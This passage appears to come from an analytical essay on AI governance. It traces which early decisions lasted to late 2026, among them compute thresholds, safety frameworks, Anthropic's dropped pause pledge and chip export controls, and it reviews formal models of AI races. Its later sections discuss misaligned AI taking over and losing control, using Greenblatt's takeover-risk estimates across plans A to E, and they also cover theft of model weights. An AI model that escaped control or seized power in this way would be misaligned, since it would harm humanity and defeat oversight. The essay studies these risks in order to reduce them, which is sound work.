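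DK2, a commenter on Schliesser's post, questioned whether we can predict the long-term effects of our choices. We would laugh at a ruler in the year 1000 who tried to increase human happiness today, and we may be no better at planning for the distant future. Keeping a superintelligent AI under tight human control, which sounds prudent, could put it under the control of the government of North Korea. This objection threatens MacAskill's third condition, that an effect should predictably change the expected value of the future. His mechanisms explain how an arrangement could last, but not whether the people who set it up could know that it was a good one.

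## Which AI governance decisions have lasted

Theory gives reasons to expect early decisions to persist, though politics can also work against them, as Page's balancing urn illustrates. Governments and AI companies have been making serious decisions about advanced AI only since about 2022, so there is little evidence yet. Seven of those decisions looked important at the time, and by December 2026 enough had happened to show which had lasted so far.

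### Compute thresholds and the 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold, poses systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the duties that follow, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. Training computation suits regulators as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, while a model can be tested only once it exists. Thresholds this high also exempt most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a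 few companies can carry out training runs at the frontier, and only once or twice a year.

Coordination should preserve a threshold like 10^26 operations, because a company that already checks its models against it for one government can do so for a second with almost no extra work.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which required only his signature. But the number remained in use after the order and the administration that issued it were gone. Six months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described 10^26 as a standard for additional scrutiny, and in September 2025 California wrote it into SB 53, its law on the most capable models. In 2026 it appeared in Utah's HB 286 and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. Republicans wrote the Utah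 bill and co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The Utah bill failed in the state senate after the White House objected.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is less common outside American legislation. The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which include thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and three of them would also license or monitor training that reaches thresholds between 10^22 and 10^25.

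A second number in the 2023 order has nearly disappeared. The order required cloud providers to report computing clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between machines. California's SB 1047 copied that definition in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left the definition out. Both numbers came from the same order and were equally precise, so precision alone does not explain why lawmakers kept only one.

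A fixed compute threshold can also stay in the law while its effect changes. If training computation grew fourfold each year, as Bommasani and colleagues estimated, the largest run in December 2026 would be about 80 times the size of the largest in October 2023. A threshold that few models had reached when Biden signed the order would then cover many. Some dangerous models could also fall below it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design may take only 10^24 in another that does more computation each time someone uses the model. None of the regimes it surveys imposes any duty based on that later computation.

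The EU's threshold would be legally easy to change. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to update it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. It may therefore have gone unchanged for two years only because of inertia. The American threshold is a better candidate for path dependence, since each new bill that used it gave the next drafter another reason to use it.

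### Safety frameworks and the pause pledge

In a safety framework, an AI company describes which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that by early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and that the frameworks had served as a foundation for SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the EU's rules, where a code of practice fills in the details. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi criticizes Anthropic but credits its policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

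Set-up costs and learning explain this sequence well. By the time the California legislature voted on SB 53, the leading companies already employed people to write frameworks and run the tests. The law required them to publish a framework and follow it, which added little to what they were already doing, so they had less reason to fight it.

Putting the frameworks into law has also made them much harder to abolish. In 2024 a company could have withdrawn its framework on its own. Removing the requirement from California's law now takes a state repeal, a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides state laws. Opponents have tried several of these routes, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed Executive Order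 14365, which set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive.

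The laws have preserved the duty to have a framework, but a company can still weaken its contents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company meets its legal obligations through separate documents. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the resulting compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. If he is right, the law protects a minimum, and the company can rewrite the stronger voluntary text as easily as before.

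PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten that text. Reputation should have made the pledge last, because a company that breaks a public promise loses trust. Rivals copying the pledge should have helped too, since a company that pauses loses less ground if its rivals also pause.

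The implied promise to pause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not last, even though earlier versions allowed exceptions. The first version allowed one only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. The second, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before facing the pressure it anticipated.

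Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company has an incentive not to admit that a model is dangerous if admitting it would force the company to stop. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. The main harm was a loss of trust, because the company had let people believe that the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

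The change had consequences within nine months. One threshold in the policy is AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model had met it. Under the old policy, reaching that level without the required safeguards would have meant a pause, unless the company used its escape clause. The new policy commits it to pursue published goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that in November Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

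### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, to test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their risks. Learning is the mechanism of path dependence most likely to keep such an institute open, since a government that closed it and later changed its mind would have to recruit testers and negotiate access to the companies' models again.

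Both institutes survived a change of government. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and in February 2025 it renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and less on bias. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, remained after Trump revoked Biden's order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work with industry on voluntary testing and to resist burdensome foreign regulation.

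Each government needed only an announcement to change its institute's name and mandate. The institutes lasted in a limited sense, because the governments kept their abilities but used them for different aims. People who pushed for the institutes in 2023 so that governments could test dangerous models would have got most of what they wanted, but those hoping for a future regulator would have got less. A cabinet secretary can still reshape the American body. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal that would have written existing federal programmes into law, but only alongside a three-year override of state AI laws.

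### Laws that changed before they applied

Statutes should last longer than orders and pledges, because changing one takes a legislative majority. The EU's AI Act is a partial exception. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

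The amendment needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so it was much harder to make than a change that needs only a signature. But once the Commission had proposed a delay, in November 2025, companies had a reason to wait, because money spent on meeting the August deadline might be spent too soon. Every company that waited made the deadline harder to enforce. So far the EU has only postponed the duties, which remain in the Act.

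Colorado went further, passing a broad AI law in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and that the legislature rewrote the law before any court had ruled. On 14 May 2026, before the original duties had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

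Both laws changed after they were passed but before they applied, which is when a law is in theory weakest. At that stage nobody has built a compliance department, learned the tests or come to rely on the protection, so almost nothing reinforces the decision. New York's RAISE Act is at the same stage until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Chip export controls

American controls on the sale of AI chips to China have lasted longer than any other decision here and have changed more often. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS stopped using the speed at which chips exchange data and adopted performance density, which measures processing power relative to chip size. BIS also required licenses for exports to more countries,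 to stop chips from reaching China through third parties.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule but left the older controls on China in place. A later rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on certain American blacklists. It lasted about six weeks. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS suspended it for a year after trade talks with China.

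The largest loosening came in December 2025, when Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that the controls had kept out of China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences, but now it would review applications case by case. It also limited sales to China to half the number of chips that American customers received. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them there.

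Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this decision for months. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had a separate reason for it, a view in Washington that a complete ban was speeding up China's development of its own chips and that selling China older chips might slow it down.

By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* attributes the delay partly to the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. Nvidia later reported 2.4 billion dollars in sales of the H200 and related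 chips for the quarter to October 2026, but about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without explaining why.

The US government could change its export rule in weeks, but this could not restore the 2022 Chinese market for American chips. Chinese firms had since invested in their own chips, engineers had learned to use them, and the Chinese government had an industry to protect. This is the clearest sign of increasing returns in the record, and it worked against a stated aim of the policy. China might have pursued its own chips anyway, though probably with less urgency while its companies could still buy the best American ones.

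The controls then tightened again. A rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule.

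BIS previously advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its October 2023 rule had prohibited the practice all along, a claim discussed in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An agency can evidently reverse its position by reinterpreting an existing rule. Congress was meanwhile considering adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would make any future loosening much harder than it was in 2025.

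### What the survivors have in common

| Decision | Form | Position in December 2026 | What a change took, or would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Technical definition | In EU and Californian law, and in later bills | A new number in each text |
| Safety frameworks | Company documents, then law | In Californian law and the EU code | A repeal, a court ruling or an overriding federal law |
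| AI safety institutes | Organisations | Renamed, with different mandates | An announcement to rename them; rebuilding if closed |
| 2023 executive order | Presidential order | Revoked | One signature |
| Pause pledge | Company promise | Dropped | A new version of the company's policy |
| EU high-risk duties | Statute not yet applied | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | An amending law |
| Refusal to sell China chips such as the H200 | Agency rule | Replaced by case-by-case review | A new rule |

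At first sight, definitions, documents and organisations have outlasted orders, pledges and deadlines. A plausible reason is that people use a definition or an organisation for purposes its creators did not intend, so new users replace those who leave. A promise to stop has only one use, and it is hardest to keep when there is a reason to stop.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. If chance alone determined which three of the seven decisions survived, the probability that they would be exactly the three in the first group would be 1 in 35. But nobody chose those groups before seeing the results. The record also includes two technical definitions that did not last, the threshold for computing clusters and the 2022 measure of chip speed. Counting them as separate cases raises the probability of a result this neat to about 1 in 8. The cases are also not independent,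 because the change of president in 2025 affected most of the American ones.

Perhaps a decision lasts when nobody powerful wants to change it, whatever its form. The chip measure failed within a year because chip designers could profit from making products that fell just below it. Few people have had a comparable reason to work against the 10^26 threshold.

### Whether interests explain the record

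This rival explanation fits most of the table without path dependence. On this view, the compute threshold survived because it exempts nearly every company, and the institutes survived because governments of both parties want to know what AI models can do. The order ended when a president with different aims took office. Anthropic dropped its pledge because competition made it harder to keep, and lobbying and trade diplomacy ended the H200 ban.

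This explanation works less well for the frameworks that passed into law. The White House, federal agencies and much of the industry have worked against state AI laws since 2025. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Yet California's SB 53 still stands, while Colorado's law gave way under similar pressure. One difference is that Colorado asked many businesses to start doing something new, whereas most of the companies SB 53 covers had already written their frameworks. The earlier voluntary step seems to have made the later law easier to comply with, as path dependence predicts. But 99 senators had also just refused to override the states, so SB 53 had powerful support too.

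The two explanations overlap because, in Pierson's account, early decisions last partly by changing what people want. Chinese chipmakers, for example, want protection from Nvidia more than they did in 2022 because the American controls helped them grow. To separate the explanations, one would have to ask whether people starting from nothing would choose the same arrangement. They might not choose the 10^26 threshold, since the objections in *Beyond Training* would give a new drafter good reason to also count the computation used to run models. Lawmakers still copy the old number, which is modest evidence that history matters here.

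Better tests are coming. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and, according to Lau and colleagues, plan to investigate the chip sales. If the H200 policy changes again and SB 53 survives another federal bill, the case that the two really differ will be somewhat stronger. But the oldest decision in the table is only four years old, so none of this can show whether any decision will last until developers build AGI, unless they build it very soon.

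Decisions may last because they require little of anyone, which would be a problem for premise 1. The formula for the value of early effort multiplies persistence, *s*, by the improvement in the odds, *g*. Suppose half of all measures last completely but improve the odds by only 1 percentage point, while the other half would improve them by 19 points but never last. The average *s* is one half and the average *g* is 10 points. Multiplying these averages gives a gain of 5 points per measure, but the true average gain is half a point. The record is too small to show that AI governance works like this, but the pause pledge was the most demanding promise in the table, and its author abandoned it before it was tested.

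## How the environment changes the odds

An early decision that lasts is worth working for only if it leads to an environment with better odds. Premise 2 concerns this condition. Estimating *g*, the size of the improvement, requires describing the environments precisely enough to compare them.

### Eight dimensions

At least eight features of a development environment could plausibly change how AGI turns out, and researchers could measure each one, at least roughly.

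| Dimension | A rough measure |
|---|---|
| Number of projects | How many developers could finish a frontier training run within a year |
| Control | Who can order a project to stop, and who can overrule that person |
| Relations between leading states | Whether each government would believe the other's report of an accident |
| Size of the lead | Months before the next developer catches up |
| Pace | Months between one level of ability and the next |
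| Security against theft | The most capable attacker the project can keep out |
| Outside inspection | What outsiders may examine, and whether they see it before release |
| Willingness to pay for safety | Months of delay the leaders would accept |

Suppose two environments initially differ only in security. In both, an American company is nine months ahead of a Chinese one, inspectors may examine its models before release, and its managers would give up six months to fix a dangerous fault. In the first environment, nobody outside the company can obtain the model's weights. In the second, Chinese intelligence can copy them within a week. When engineers find a fault, the first company can stop for six months and still be ahead. If the second company stops, its rival can spend most of those six months using the faulty model. The same willingness to stop therefore gives much less protection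 in the second environment.

People who want the United States to "win" have not yet described an environment, because the United States could win in very different ones. An American company might finish two weeks ahead of a Chinese one after skipping its last round of tests, or an American project might be two years ahead and spend one of them on safety. The president, a board of directors or a single founder could control the winning system.

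"Regulated" is also too broad a description. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The economist Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. An industry under this accord is regulated in a sense, as is one in which a government caps the share of computing power that each company may spend on making its models more capable. In Gan's model of competing developers, only the cap slows the race.

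Fewer dimensions can be enough for a first sketch. The European think tank CFG arranges its five scenarios for advanced AI by the speed of progress and the concentration of development. But those two axes don't distinguish a private monopoly from a government monopoly, a difference that would matter a great deal to many people.

### Four routes to the outcome

The setting affects the outcome most directly through the time it leaves for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* explains this with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the highest level of ability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the range is above the frontier. Suppose the range starts at 4 and rises by two levels a year, while the frontier starts at 3 and rises by three. The frontier overtakes the range after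 one year. If the frontier had also risen by only two levels a year, it would have stayed below the range.

Racing also makes it harder to have AI systems do much of the safety research. It shortens the time researchers have to use systems of a given ability before more dangerous ones replace them, which reduces the total AI labour available for safety.

Slower development can also increase risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a model of a given ability in use, which grows every month, from the risk of training a stronger model with unknown properties. A slower project is exposed to the first risk for longer, so the delay would only add risk if its researchers learned nothing useful in that time. The value of time also depends on how hard alignment is. The forum post *different senses of alignment by default* describes a middle case in which ordinary practice would fail but targeted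 research and plausible policies could prevent catastrophe. The environment should matter most in that case. Extra time does little to prevent a takeover if AI systems turn out well without special effort, and a few more years will not help if nobody can solve the problem in any realistic period.

Competition can also give developers an incentive to cut corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even officials who take the danger seriously might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. The number of projects, the size of the lead and relations between states all affect how strong this incentive is.

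Dangerous systems can also spread through theft. If each of five projects has an independent 2 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 10 percent (1 − 0.98^5). A single project would have only a 2 percent chance if it were no more tempting a target than each of the five, which is doubtful.

The last route is concentration of power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare detailed plans for dealing with theft of its model weights and with "internal power grabs", in which people inside the project seize control of it. Merging projects may reduce the danger of theft but increase the danger of an internal power grab, which is one reason people disagree about merging them.

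Publishing research openly would weaken the race between developers, but it would also do harm by giving the findings to foreign rivals and presumably terrorists. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, they would all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. Real publication is late and incomplete, so it would weaken the race less than it does in the model.

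### A race between two teams

Of the four routes, the incentive to cut corners has received the most formal treatment. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

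A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions gives a team as large an advantage as the most skilled team has over the least skilled. When µ is 10, it gives an advantage only a tenth as large as that skill gap.

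Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Its own success would be worth *s* to it on average and a rival's *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth an extra *se*. The cut therefore gains the team ε × *se*/µ. The cost is that its AI becomes more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. No team has a reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

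*s* = µ/(*en*).

This is a Nash equilibrium. If µ is *en* or more, every team chooses complete safety.

Two teams with the greatest enmity, *e* = 1, choose a safety level of one half when µ is 1, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. When µ is 2, they choose complete safety, and the chance falls to zero.

If both teams start with complete safety, each wins half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. When µ is 1, a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins about 60 percent of the time, and its average payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and if they keep undercutting each other, both end up with a safety of 0.5 and an average payoff of only 0.25, half of what they started with. When µ is 2, the same initial cut raises the chance of winning to only about 55 percent, and the payoff falls slightly, to 0.49, so neither team cuts its safety.

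The formula also shows how the number of teams and the enmity between them affect the risk. With five teams instead of two, and µ and *e* both equal to 1, safety falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero. Nobody can do much about µ, which depends on the technology, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which teams gain little by being reckless.

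### Why information can raise the danger

In the model, the risks teams take depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With *e* equal to 1, the second team would rather win with almost no precautions than lose. The leader must therefore be able to beat a rival that takes none, which limits its own precautions to the size of its lead.

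The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

For the second row, imagine that the two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is only 0.2 ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. If its rival's capability had been 0.4, the leader would have seen that it was far ahead and taken full precautions. Public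 knowledge makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safe. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell which kind of race they are in, and when µ is 2 they have no reason to reduce their precautions.

The result is better read as a warning about rankings that show which team is ahead than as an argument against outside inspection. The information in the model is about the teams' capabilities, not their precautions, so the model does not cover an inspector who could assure each team that the other was keeping its safety level high.

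The model is deliberately simple. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they left out, including different levels of enmity between teams, uncertain information about capabilities and a race that develops over time. In the model, teams also cannot pause, nobody can steal anything, and time does not make anything safer. Only the first AI can cause a disaster, so a careful winner makes everyone safe even if four careless teams are a week behind. A disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, even though the disaster might include the team's own extinction.

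### What later models change

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats losing the race and losing control of the technology as separate harms. It assumes that each government either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When catastrophe can be worse than living under a rival's technological supremacy, even a purely self-interested government may prefer to pause. The choice therefore depends on how much leaders fear each outcome, as well as how much they dislike each other.

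The result about information has also become more complicated. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, one of which is to lower it, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Once developers can watch each other and respond, secrecy also becomes dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each keep developing until they decide to stop for good. Even if its rival stands still, a firm has reason to continue as long as further work raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, if another month of work would raise future profits by 3 percent, the firm would continue if the added risk were 2 percent but stop if it were 4 percent.

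If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk has grown to match the gain. If each learns of the other's stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, by making each wait for the other to stop first, although even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

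*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which two firms can change speed or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low compared with the profits, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. The reverse holds when the danger is high, and in between, either can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

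Early effort could matter most in the middle region, where the same technology, profits and danger can lead to either a race or restraint. What each firm expects of the other could decide which one arises, so an early agreement or a public show of good faith might have a large effect. In the other two regions, incentives largely determine the outcome, and the same effort would probably be wasted.

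More competitors usually make things worse in the later models too, though for different reasons. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give firms a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety, and find that splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competing firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Being behind can also encourage restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

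Gan goes furthest in quantifying the difference. His model begins when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent.

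Gan assumed the first pair of figures and derived only the second, so they don't establish that *g* is as large as it looks. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. He calls the numbers illustrative. To estimate the benefit of delay, he also assumed that each extra month of safety research removes about 8 percent of the remaining danger, however much research has already been done. Over the 51 additional months, that alone would cut the danger to about one-eightieth. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, as in many fields, a common rule would help less. The model gives stronger support for preferring a common rule to restraint by one company than for either percentage.

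### Greenblatt's five plans

Some people estimate the odds directly, without a model. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, describes five situations that differ in how much political will exists to prevent AI takeover. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company has two to nine months and spends them on alignment before handing work over to AI systems. Under Plan D, only a small team inside the company is trying to prevent takeover, with limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort, so the first task is to create some political will.

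According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of takeover range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, the total risk would be 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 75, or 41 percent. If some effort made Plan A 60 percent likely and Plan E 40 percent likely, the total would be 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 75, or 34.2 percent. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the risk by 0.10 × (75 − 7), or 6.8 points, whatever the starting odds.

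Few people or organisations could move the world that far. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies. This is consistent with a large gap in risk between A and E. If a campaign for international cooperation shifts a tenth of a percentage point of probability from E to A, the total risk falls by 0.068 points. If Plan D has a 40 percent chance of happening and better preparation lowers the risk in that case by 1 point, the total risk falls by 0.4 points, about six times as much, without any change in the environment.

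The AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's figures, is more ambitious. Its *AI 2040*, which also calls its proposal "Plan A", describes a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, not as a prediction.

Greenblatt's figures are one person's judgements, and other informed people would choose different ones. If the true risks were 20 and 50 percent, the same ten-point shift would lower the total risk by 3 points. Someone who thinks alignment is easy might put both risks near zero, and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible might put both near 100 percent. In either case, the shift would give them little reason to prefer Plan A.

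The estimates also cover only misalignment. Suppose the institutions needed for Plan A made lasting tyranny 10 points more likely than under Plan E, and that tyranny is as bad as a takeover. If the two risks add, the benefit of the shift falls from 6.8 points to 5.8, and Plan A is still much better. But more similar environments may differ by only a few points in takeover risk, and then a modest difference in the risk of tyranny or war could change which one is better.

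### Causing a better environment or finding oneself in one

Greenblatt's figures give the risk in worlds that have a certain amount of political will. Even if those estimates were perfect, someone deciding what to work on would still need to know how much creating that political will would reduce the risk. That reduction is harder to estimate, and it can be very different from the difference in risk between worlds with more and less political will.

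Suppose that in half of possible worlds the people who run AI companies are cautious, and in the other half they are reckless. In the cautious worlds, the risk of takeover is 20 percent without an international agreement and 10 percent with one. In the reckless worlds, it is 70 percent without an agreement and 60 percent with one. So an agreement lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in either kind of world. But cautious companies are easier for governments to work with, so agreements arise in 90 percent of the cautious worlds and only 10 percent of the reckless ones.

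Among the worlds with an agreement, the average risk is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60, or 15 percent. Among those without one, it is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 70, or 65 percent. Someone who compared these averages would conclude that an agreement lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, five times its real effect. Most of the gap is there because agreements tend to arise where the companies were already careful.

A simple comparison of worlds with and without an agreement can also make agreements look less useful than they are. Governments may cooperate only after a frightening accident, in which case agreements would be most common in worlds where alignment is unusually hard. The risk in those worlds could be high despite the agreement.

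Political will is especially hard to interpret because it affects many dimensions at once. A world that gets Plan A probably also has inspectors, a slower pace, trust between states, and leaders who would accept years of delay. But a campaign might secure a treaty without changing anything else. If governments signed under pressure and privately still wanted to race, they would look for gaps in the treaty, and the result could be closer to Plan E than the treaty's text suggested.

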